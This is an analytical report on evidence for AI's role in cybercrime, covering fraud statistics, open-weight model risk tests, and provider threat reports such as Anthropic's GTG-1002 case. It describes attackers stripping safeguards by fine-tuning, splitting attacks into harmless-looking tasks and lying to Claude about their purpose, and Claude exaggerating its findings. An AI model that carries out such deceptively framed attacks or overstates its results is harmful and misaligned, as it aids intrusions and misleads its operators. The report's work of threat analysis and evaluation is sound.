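Annual losses grew more in dollars after 2022, although they grew less in percentage terms. They rose by $6.8 billion between 2019 and 2022 and by $10.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. Quoting only one of these measures can make the case for blaming AI seem stronger or weaker.

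Neither comparison can isolate the effect of AI, because nobody knows how much victims would have lost without it. The early years included the pandemic, when people shopped and socialised more online, and a boom in cryptocurrency, which gave scammers a way to receive large payments that banks could not reverse. Without language models, growth might have slowed sharply after 2022, or the scam compounds might have grown at the same rate using forced labour and ordinary translation software. The totals also depend on how many victims report their losses.

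Phishing complaints are also hard to interpret. Heiding and colleagues cite a rise from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no notable increase between 2022 and 2023, so most of the rise came before criminals had ChatGPT. By 2025 the number had fallen to 191,561. Yet Reuters reported that phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over had risen more than eightfold in 2024. Since total complaints were well below their 2023 level at the time, that jump may have more to do with how people labelled their complaints than with what criminals did.

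### The Arup video call

The best-known AI fraud against a company took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a secret transaction. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call where he saw and heard what appeared to be the financial officer and several other colleagues. He made 15 transfers, worth HK$200 million (about $25 million), before checking with head office and discovering the fraud.

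Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. The criminals had apparently prepared the video in advance from public recordings and added imitation voices, so they didn't need software that could hold a conversation. Arup said nobody had broken into its computer systems.

A ChatGPT-class model could have written the first message in the Arup case, but no public evidence shows that one did. That message made the employee suspicious. Faked video and voice, which come from different kinds of AI, then persuaded him. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI can help criminals steal a large sum, but it provides little evidence about language models. Criminals had impersonated executives by email and phone for years, but now seeing several familiar colleagues no longer proved that a request was genuine.

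### Outsider Enterprise

In June 2026, the FBI, Google and the network firm Lumen disrupted Outsider Enterprise, a much larger fraud business that rented out phishing kits and the servers to run them. ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026) reports that the service used AI to create fake websites that collected passwords and card details.

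According to Aviatrix, a network security firm, the service was based in China, had been active since July 2023 and had helped criminals reach victims in 55 countries. Its customers sent more than 2.5 million fraudulent text messages to Android phones in two weeks. Investigators linked it to about 3.8 million stolen card records, and Aviatrix reports estimated losses of $1.9 billion. The authorities seized administrative servers, an online shop and about $100,000 in cryptocurrency, and Google sued the people running the infrastructure.

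The $1.9 billion estimate works out to exactly $500 for each of the 3.8 million cards. American federal sentencing guidelines set $500 as the minimum loss per stolen card, so the estimate may come from multiplying the two numbers and is probably not a count of stolen money. Many stolen cards never produce a successful payment, because banks cancel them or block the charges, while others lead to losses far above $500. The estimate also covers up to three years of activity, so it can't be compared directly with the FBI's figures for 2025.

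In *News reaction* (2026), Adam Issa of the security firm NCC Group called the "AI-ification of cybercrime" one of the defining trends of the year. Outsider shows that a large criminal service found AI useful enough to build into its product. Its customers benefited without needing to know how to use a model, which makes Outsider more important than the isolated experiments that members of criminal forums described.

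The phishing kits that criminals rented before ChatGPT already included convincing copies of bank and delivery websites. AI may have let Outsider imitate more brands or replace blocked sites faster, but the published totals don't separate AI's effect from that of the text-message senders, the rented servers and the criminals who used the stolen cards. To measure it, investigators would need to compare the number of sites, customers and stolen cards before and after Outsider adopted AI, or compare Outsider with a rival that built its sites by hand.

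## Llama 3 and gpt-oss: testing models whose weights anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't ban a phisher from using them or delete his copy. The phisher can also train the model to stop refusing, or download one of the many uncensored versions.

### Why open weights change the assessment

OpenAI could release its hosted models to a few users first, discover that its forecasts of misuse were wrong and adjust, but a developer who publishes weights has to get the decision right beforehand. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that developers should act on warning signs at a lower level of ability for an open model than for a hosted one, because no later safeguard will reduce the risk. Fixes are also hard to deliver, since a corrected version only helps people who choose to install it.

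Refusal rates also become less informative. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open-weight models reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker will alter the model before using it, so the developer needs to know what the altered version can do.

The comparison with existing tools also matters more when anyone can download a model's weights. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little danger. It may also help defenders, who can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier. Meta and OpenAI both made this argument when they released open-weight models, and they tested it in different ways.

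### Meta's trial with experts and beginners

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) details the security tests of Llama 3 that Meta published in July 2024. The most informative was a human uplift trial of the largest version, Llama 3 405B. It had the same aim as DFRLab's comparison of ChatGPT with web search but included many more participants.

Sixty-two Meta employees took part, half with professional or competitive hacking experience and half technical staff without it. Each spent an hour attacking a practice computer with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one with the search engine and a version of Llama 3 without safeguards. Both computers were among the easier ones on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, and Meta randomized which computer came first. An attack had four phases: finding the services running on the computer, identifying a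 weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control. Participants reported their own progress, and the study's leader checked it against a record of what they had typed.

The beginners completed 32 phases without Llama 3 and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent. On phases they reached in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with it. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no beginner gained full control of a computer in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to beginners was "marginal and inconsistent".

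The beginners had a better opinion of the model. Twenty-two of the 31 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with it, but participants' opinions were almost unrelated to how much faster they had worked. This is a reason to be cautious about forum posts in which criminals praise or dismiss a chatbot.

### How large an uplift Meta could have missed

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Beginners completed 32 phases without Llama 3 and 39 with it. If each completed phase counts as an independent event, that result is compatible with anything from about 24 per cent fewer phases with the model to about 94 per cent more. The true increase would have had to be about 85 per cent, from 32 phases to 59, for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The trial would probably have missed a 50 per cent increase.

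These figures are approximate because the same people worked in both hours and had to finish each phase before starting the next. Wan and colleagues used a test that accounted for timing and got a similar result. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large about a third of the time. They acknowledged that the trial could detect only large effects.

The finding that no beginner gained full control has the same weakness. When none of 31 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 9 per cent. At that rate, if thousands of beginners tried, hundreds might succeed.

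Everyone used Llama 3 in the second hour, which would have been a problem even in a larger trial. Practice in the first hour could have made the model look more useful than it was, while tiredness or meetings scheduled straight afterwards could have made it look less useful. Meta could have avoided this by giving half the participants the model in the first hour instead. The beginners were also technology employees who knew how to use a Linux terminal, so they started with more technical skill than many would-be criminals.

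The trial is therefore good evidence that Llama 3 did not turn ordinary technical staff into competent hackers within an hour, but only weak evidence that the model gave them no help.

### Simulated phishing and ransomware

To test spear phishing, Meta invented people with jobs, interests and cultural backgrounds, and had one model play them while the model being tested tried to win their trust and persuade them to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Each tested model had 250 of these conversations, which another model scored. To check the scores, four people rated ten conversations from each tested model on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written them.

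The human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average score of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B, an earlier open-weight model, 1.53. A score of 3 meant a moderate ability to build rapport and present somewhat convincing arguments. The automated judge's scores broadly matched theirs, and it rated both GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B.

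The result for Qwen 2 is the most relevant to Meta's decision because phishers could already download that model, so Llama 3 probably wouldn't have given them a better tool. GPT-4 Turbo is a less suitable comparison because OpenAI could monitor its users. The scores help rank models but, like those from OpenAI's MakeMePay test, are a poor guide to how real people would respond.

In the third test, models tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on their own. In each attempt, a model had 100 turns to send commands from one machine and try to take over another. Meta ran 85 attempts with four models, including 43 attempts with two sizes of Llama 3. The models were good at identifying the services running on the target, and Llama 3 70B completed over half of the least sophisticated tasks. But the models failed entirely to exploit vulnerabilities and completed none of the tasks that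 Meta classed as high-risk.

Meta used a simple set-up for this test, with one model and no elaborate planning. Wan and colleagues cite work at Google in which better supporting software raised models' scores on Meta's previous set of tests by up to 20 times. A low score from a basic set-up is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could get from the same model. Because the weights are open, attackers also have years to improve the software around the model.

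Meta recommended adding its Llama Guard 3 filter, which roughly halved how often Llama 3 405B helped with requests related to cyberattacks. It also blocked about 10 per cent of borderline but acceptable requests. The filter protects only the services that install it, and criminals who run Llama 3 themselves have no reason to install it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They trained it to comply with harmful requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They were simulating an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

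Removing the safeguards was easy. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The change made little difference to the hacking test results, because the original model had never refused those tasks.

The extra hacking training also made little difference. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them.

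The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A model that became better at long tasks in general would therefore probably become better at hacking, even if nobody trained it to hack.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for vulnerabilities on his own computer might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a company's live network would probably give him away.

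OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which, under its Preparedness Framework, a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. Since the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could produce was no more capable than o3 in cybersecurity, it concluded that gpt-oss was below "High" too. This argument is stronger than one based on refusal rates, because it still applies after an attacker removes the safeguards.

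OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. It compared gpt-oss with three of them, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but only in biology. In hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3. The published results therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was not highly dangerous in hacking, but they don't show that attackers could already download an equally capable model.

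Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their worst case might not be the worst possible, partly because their training material contained no real examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities and their supporting software was basic. They also warned that if every developer argues that its model is only slightly better than the last one, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

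### Whether a capability score measures risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda list Meta's study among those that treat success at hacking tasks as direct evidence of risk, without assessing how readily attackers would use the model or how much harm would follow. They think the harm depends on how capable and ill-intentioned the model's users are, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't carry out attacks before.

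To illustrate the argument, the researchers wrote 100 technical questions based on attackers' known methods, but worded them as an ordinary programmer or administrator might. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the questions and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly. When the researchers used openly criminal requests from an existing set, the models complied with only 8 to 34 per cent. Developers who test refusals with such requests will therefore overestimate how well their safeguards work.

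Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, even though the model helped with nearly every request and was right about half the time. They thought the answers would let attackers learn existing techniques faster, but wouldn't let them attack many more victims at once or enable a complete beginner to finish an attack. This rating is also a judgement, because they had no figures for how many attackers used chatbots in this way or how much it helped them.

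Their criticism applies more to Meta's ransomware simulation than to its human trial. The trial compared the model with ordinary web search and reported results for beginners and experts separately, so it addressed who might benefit, but not whether criminals would bother to use Llama 3 or what they would do after breaking in.

One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testing many of them gives an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw the model after release if criminals adopt it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also said they would be more worried if an open-weight model without safety training did much better on their questions.

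### The cost of each stage of an attack

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2025 addresses part of this criticism, although Rodriguez and colleagues did not present it as a reply. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Economists track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the framework tracks the cost of seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The team used records of real attacks and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, then chose tests for those stages. They aim to score how much cheaper the model makes an attack, which gives some indication of whether attackers would use it.

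Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at avoiding detection or identification, succeeding in 40 per cent of those tasks. It succeeded in 30 per cent of tasks in malware development, 11 per cent in information gathering and 6 per cent in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues noted that earlier tests had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evasion. Developers may therefore have focused on the stage where models helped least.

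With only 50 challenges, the two lowest success rates could each represent a single success. The team measured how often the model succeeded, not how many hours or dollars it saved, so its conclusions about those savings are estimates. The team also relied on Google's records of how attackers had tried to use AI, including Gemini. A developer that releases its model's weights doesn't have such records for that model.

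### Beginners in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a larger trial of how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by the American research institute RAND, describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from using AI. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost never completed the harder challenges.

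A few months later, RAND reached a very different conclusion about newer systems. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

A likely reason is that a beginner using a chatbot has to understand each answer, carry it out and notice when it is wrong, while an agent can do much of this itself. The models had also improved, so RAND's two results don't show how much of the change came from using an agent and how much from better models. Still, a trial in which people only ask for advice can underestimate what an agent can do.

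Competition results suggest that skill still mattered in early 2026. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Hack The Box's analysis of a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned AI agents, so those that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

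### How far open-weight models lag behind

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated how long abilities like those RAND found in agents take to reach models that nobody can monitor. It tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, whose models attackers used in the ARTEX intrusions that autumn. AISI then looked for the earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

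AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and several cyber ranges. The range it describes in most detail involves a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
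| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This estimate is slightly generous to DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the strongest of its time. AISI gave the long attacks less weight because it had fewer of them, and its cyber ranges had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

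In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models continued to lag closed ones by the same amount of time, they would match these two between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether this would happen. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks but far behind the leading American models.

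Price may matter to criminals as much as ability. AISI calculated that one run of a long attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But those prices are for hosted versions, and criminals need their own hardware to avoid being banned by the operators. Tse and colleagues argue that running and altering the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced attackers can misuse them this way.

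### What Chinese developers publish

Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues and published it in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework adapts an earlier one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. It keeps that framework's "red lines", outcomes that developers must not allow, and its "yellow lines", early warnings that require stronger protection. Both cover cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

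To decide how close a model is to these thresholds, developers are supposed to consider what it can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm. This partly answers Lukošiūtė and Swanda.

A framework describes how a developer should assess its models but doesn't report what a particular test found. Z.AI's framework also came out five months after GLM-5.2, so it can't show how the company assessed that model before releasing it. AISI independently tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that their safeguards were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but usually did it when AISI tried again. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks.

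## What OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic found their users doing

Developers of hosted models can read their users' requests, and since February 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have published threat reports on the hackers and fraudsters they caught. The first described state hackers asking for translations and short scripts. By late 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which its model did most of the hacking.

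### Five state groups in February 2024

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to governments. Security staff at Microsoft, its partner, were tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them state-backed, by the servers and online identities they used. Microsoft shared this information with OpenAI, which used it to find the five groups among its users.

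| Group (Microsoft's name) | Linked to | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting text, probably for spear phishing; understanding published vulnerabilities |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; pieces of code; ways to avoid detection |
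| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Research on intelligence agencies and prominent people; translating technical papers; fixing code |

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes phishing emails that the hacking group Crimson Sandstorm wrote with a language model. One was made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the group had built. A second group, Salmon Typhoon, mostly used the model as a search engine. The model refused Salmon Typhoon's requests for code that looked malicious.

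OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what existing tools could do. OpenAI said its red-teamers had reached the same conclusion before the model's release. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models, and thought the state-affiliated groups were treating AI as another productivity tool.

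The requests fit the red-teamers' findings, since most were for text, research and simple code. But neither company published the number of accounts or requests, and neither reported whether anyone had fallen for the phishing emails. The search also started from groups that Microsoft already knew, so it could not have found newcomers. Established state hackers have trained staff, so they probably need a chatbot's help less than most attackers do.

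Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28, remained interested in AI after losing its accounts. Google caught the group using PROMPTSTEAL 16 months later.

### How the companies' conclusions changed

Google reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, state hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini for security research, coding and propaganda, but Google found no novel techniques.

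OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. That total includes networks running scams, covert propaganda and government surveillance, so it is not a count of hacking groups. OpenAI thought attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, and found no evidence that its models had given them new tactics or offensive capabilities.

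Besides the Russian-speaking malware developers, the October cases included a set of accounts that showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence and used ChatGPT for phishing messages and scripts. OpenAI noted that the email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is some evidence that the people who asked for the messages were also sending them.

A month later, Google reported PROMPTSTEAL and the other malware that queries a model while it runs. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, contrasted this with January, when hackers had used Gemini mostly for productivity. But much of the new malware was experimental.

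Most of Google's other cases in November resembled those of January. One group with apparent links to China used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, including work on unfamiliar cloud systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group classed this as a productivity gain. But if the group could not have attacked those systems without Gemini, Rodriguez and colleagues would call it capability uplift, because the group could now attack a new kind of target.

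The companies can also understate the harm by emphasizing novelty. A gang that uses ordinary methods against ten times as many businesses may do far more damage without inventing anything.

Using AI models hurt some attackers more than it helped them. An Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the wider campaign.

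In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group again reported mainly productivity gains, this time in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) found that most malicious use still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided what to deploy. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents, but not at scale, and thought the agents' unreliability and the risk to attackers' own operations were limiting their use.

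Microsoft's main example was North Korean workers who get remote IT jobs under false identities. They use AI to invent and maintain these identities with little effort. The employer then gives them access to its systems, so they don't need an exploit.

Google reported a more technical change in the second quarter of 2026. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) describes the first time Larsen's team at Google identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that the team believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google also found that groups linked to China and North Korea were combining models with specialised security data to look for vulnerabilities. In 2023, OpenAI's testers had found GPT-4 worse than existing tools at this work.

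### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's cases from 2025 were more serious than those the other companies had described. In August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported a large extortion operation, in which the attacker stole data and demanded money to keep it private. The attacker used Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them.

Anthropic had identified the activity in June. The attacker first got into the victims' networks through compromised VPNs, the connections that let staff work remotely, and a person directed the operation throughout. The company called this "vibe hacking", after vibe coding. It later explained that the operator, who may not understand the targeted systems, sets a general goal, such as retrieving data from a group of targets, and lets the model inspect the systems, write and run scripts, and try again until it succeeds.

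The August report also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Hughes and colleagues looked for this sort of newcomer on the forums and found none. But beginners could already rent ransomware, so his customers may have gained nothing. Making a program to sell is also easier than carrying out an attack with it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and investigated it for ten days. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company called GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful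 break-ins.

The hackers had built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked like legitimate security work, and the hackers lied to Claude about the tasks' purpose. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the organisation's systems, looked for a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and checked whether it would work. After a person approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords, found out which other systems they opened, and copied and sorted data. People also approved the use of stolen passwords on other systems and decided which data to take.

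In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a way into a system and exploring it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. In another, a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps 4 to 6 important human decisions.

Overall, Anthropic attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to Claude, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. It did not say whether this was a share of commands, hours or tasks. In both examples, Claude accounted for at least 86 per cent of the working time, so the estimate is plausible as a share of hours. But it leaves out the work of building the program that ran the attacks, which probably required much of the skill.

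Claude also made mistakes. It often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes it reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check all its results, which professional spies can do but beginners often can't. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over the evidence

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims, gave no exact number of break-ins, and published none of the attackers' server addresses or file samples. Security teams use such details, called indicators of compromise, to search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. The authorities and those organisations may have been able to confirm parts of the account.

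Anthropic also corrected one of its few precise figures. It first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then a day later changed this to thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing commands, but conventional hacking tools can easily exceed it, so speed alone is weak evidence of what the model contributed.

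A related objection is that the group did much of its work with known tools. Anthropic acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source security-testing software, such as network scanners and password crackers. It replied that the coordination of these tools was new, and that other attackers could copy the approach because the tools were free.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an attack must use new tools to be important, but it doesn't show how much Claude added. Anthropic didn't estimate how many organisations the same hackers could have attacked in the same weeks with conventional automation, which is the relevant comparison. The company could read the requests, so it was well placed to know what its model had done. Its claims about autonomy are therefore better supported than its broader claim that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks.

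Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, drew similar criticism. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". By then Anthropic had started to publish more, including indicators of compromise for several cases. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the report also included snippets of malicious code and requests. Microsoft had independently described one of the attack methods in July. These details make the 2026 cases easier to check, but they add no evidence about GTG-1002.

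### Anthropic's cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the operations it describes, models carried out or coordinated attacks instead of just answering questions. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

One was a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. The group did this beforehand on its own computers, so the malware didn't need to contact a model from the victim's network, unlike the self-rewriting malware that researchers demonstrated in 2023. Anthropic thought this could, at least in theory,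 let attackers get past new detections faster than defenders produced them.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing and ransoming data, also used Claude. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

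Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, included two undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations and had agents search security products for unknown vulnerabilities while its members were away. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible vulnerabilities in a month, but models can report flaws that don't exist. The group confirmed several other vulnerabilities in its own laboratory.

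In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and broke into at least four websites. The activist also stole about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. Some of the records revealed people's political opinions.

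In these cases, people who were not beginners used AI to do work that would previously have needed a larger team. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and one of the Changsha students had interned at a security company. The cases therefore support a narrower claim than the one reported by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, which summarised Anthropic's conclusion as AI having removed the skill advantage that separated state hackers from lone criminals.

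Anthropic warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable and novel it had found. The attackers in the hacking cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos.

### The 832 banned accounts

A collection of remarkable cases can't show what most malicious users do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a broader group, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify. It used a summary of each account's activity to identify the techniques involved and match them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

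Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of the accounts had used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, as GTG-1002 did.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds ratings of the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Many traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. The team added them instead so that it would notice someone who had built working malware even if there was no known victim. The score therefore measures how worried Anthropic should be, rather than predicting that an attack will succeed.

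The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the number of techniques. The least skilled users used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, which the company attributed to AI doing technical work that people once had to do themselves. But these counts cover techniques that came up in people's use of the model. An expert may not need help with the hardest steps, while a beginner may ask about every step and fail at most of them. The similar totals don't show that the two groups were equally capable, and without a figure from before AI, they don't show that the gap narrowed either.

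The number of techniques an account used was also a poor measure of how dangerous it was. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues thought it stood out because the software around the model linked the techniques into one largely automatic operation.

### What detection and scoring could do to the figures

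Better detection could partly explain the rise from 33 to 56 per cent, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there were 1,000 malicious accounts in each half of the year, 333 of them medium risk or higher. If Anthropic caught 20 per cent of the accounts at every risk level in the first half, a third of the banned accounts would be medium risk or higher. If it then caught half of these higher-risk accounts in the second half but still 20 per cent of the others, the share would rise to about 56 per cent, even though the attackers had not changed.

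Anthropic improved its detection during the year. After finding GTG-1002 in September 2025, it strengthened its filters for hacking and started developing ways to spot autonomous attacks early. These changes would have helped it find the accounts most likely to receive high scores, but it is unknown whether they improved detection by as much as the example requires. Requiring accounts to have enough detail could also have affected the sample, since someone who runs a long operation through Claude Code leaves more to analyse than someone who asks a few questions.

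The result is the share of accounts above a cutoff score, so even a modest rise in scores could increase it sharply. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points on the 100-point scale would increase the share from 33 to 56 per cent. The scores are also based partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful activity. If these filters became more sensitive during the year, an account could score higher for the same behaviour.

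Other figures changed less. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searching for accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9 per cent more frequent, while phishing became 8.6 per cent less frequent. Guru and colleagues argue that this shift towards work inside networks supports their interpretation. The shift is consistent with it, but a company that got better at finding intruders would also see the same change.

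Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by rescoring all the accounts with the same version of its classifiers, then counting only those that its March 2025 detection system would have caught. If the share still rose sharply, the attackers' behaviour had probably changed.

### What providers can't see

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records don't show what attackers do with another company's model, such as the DeepSeek model the ARTEX intruders used in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that malicious users may switch between models at different stages of an operation. Each company might then see a few harmless-looking requests and miss the attack.

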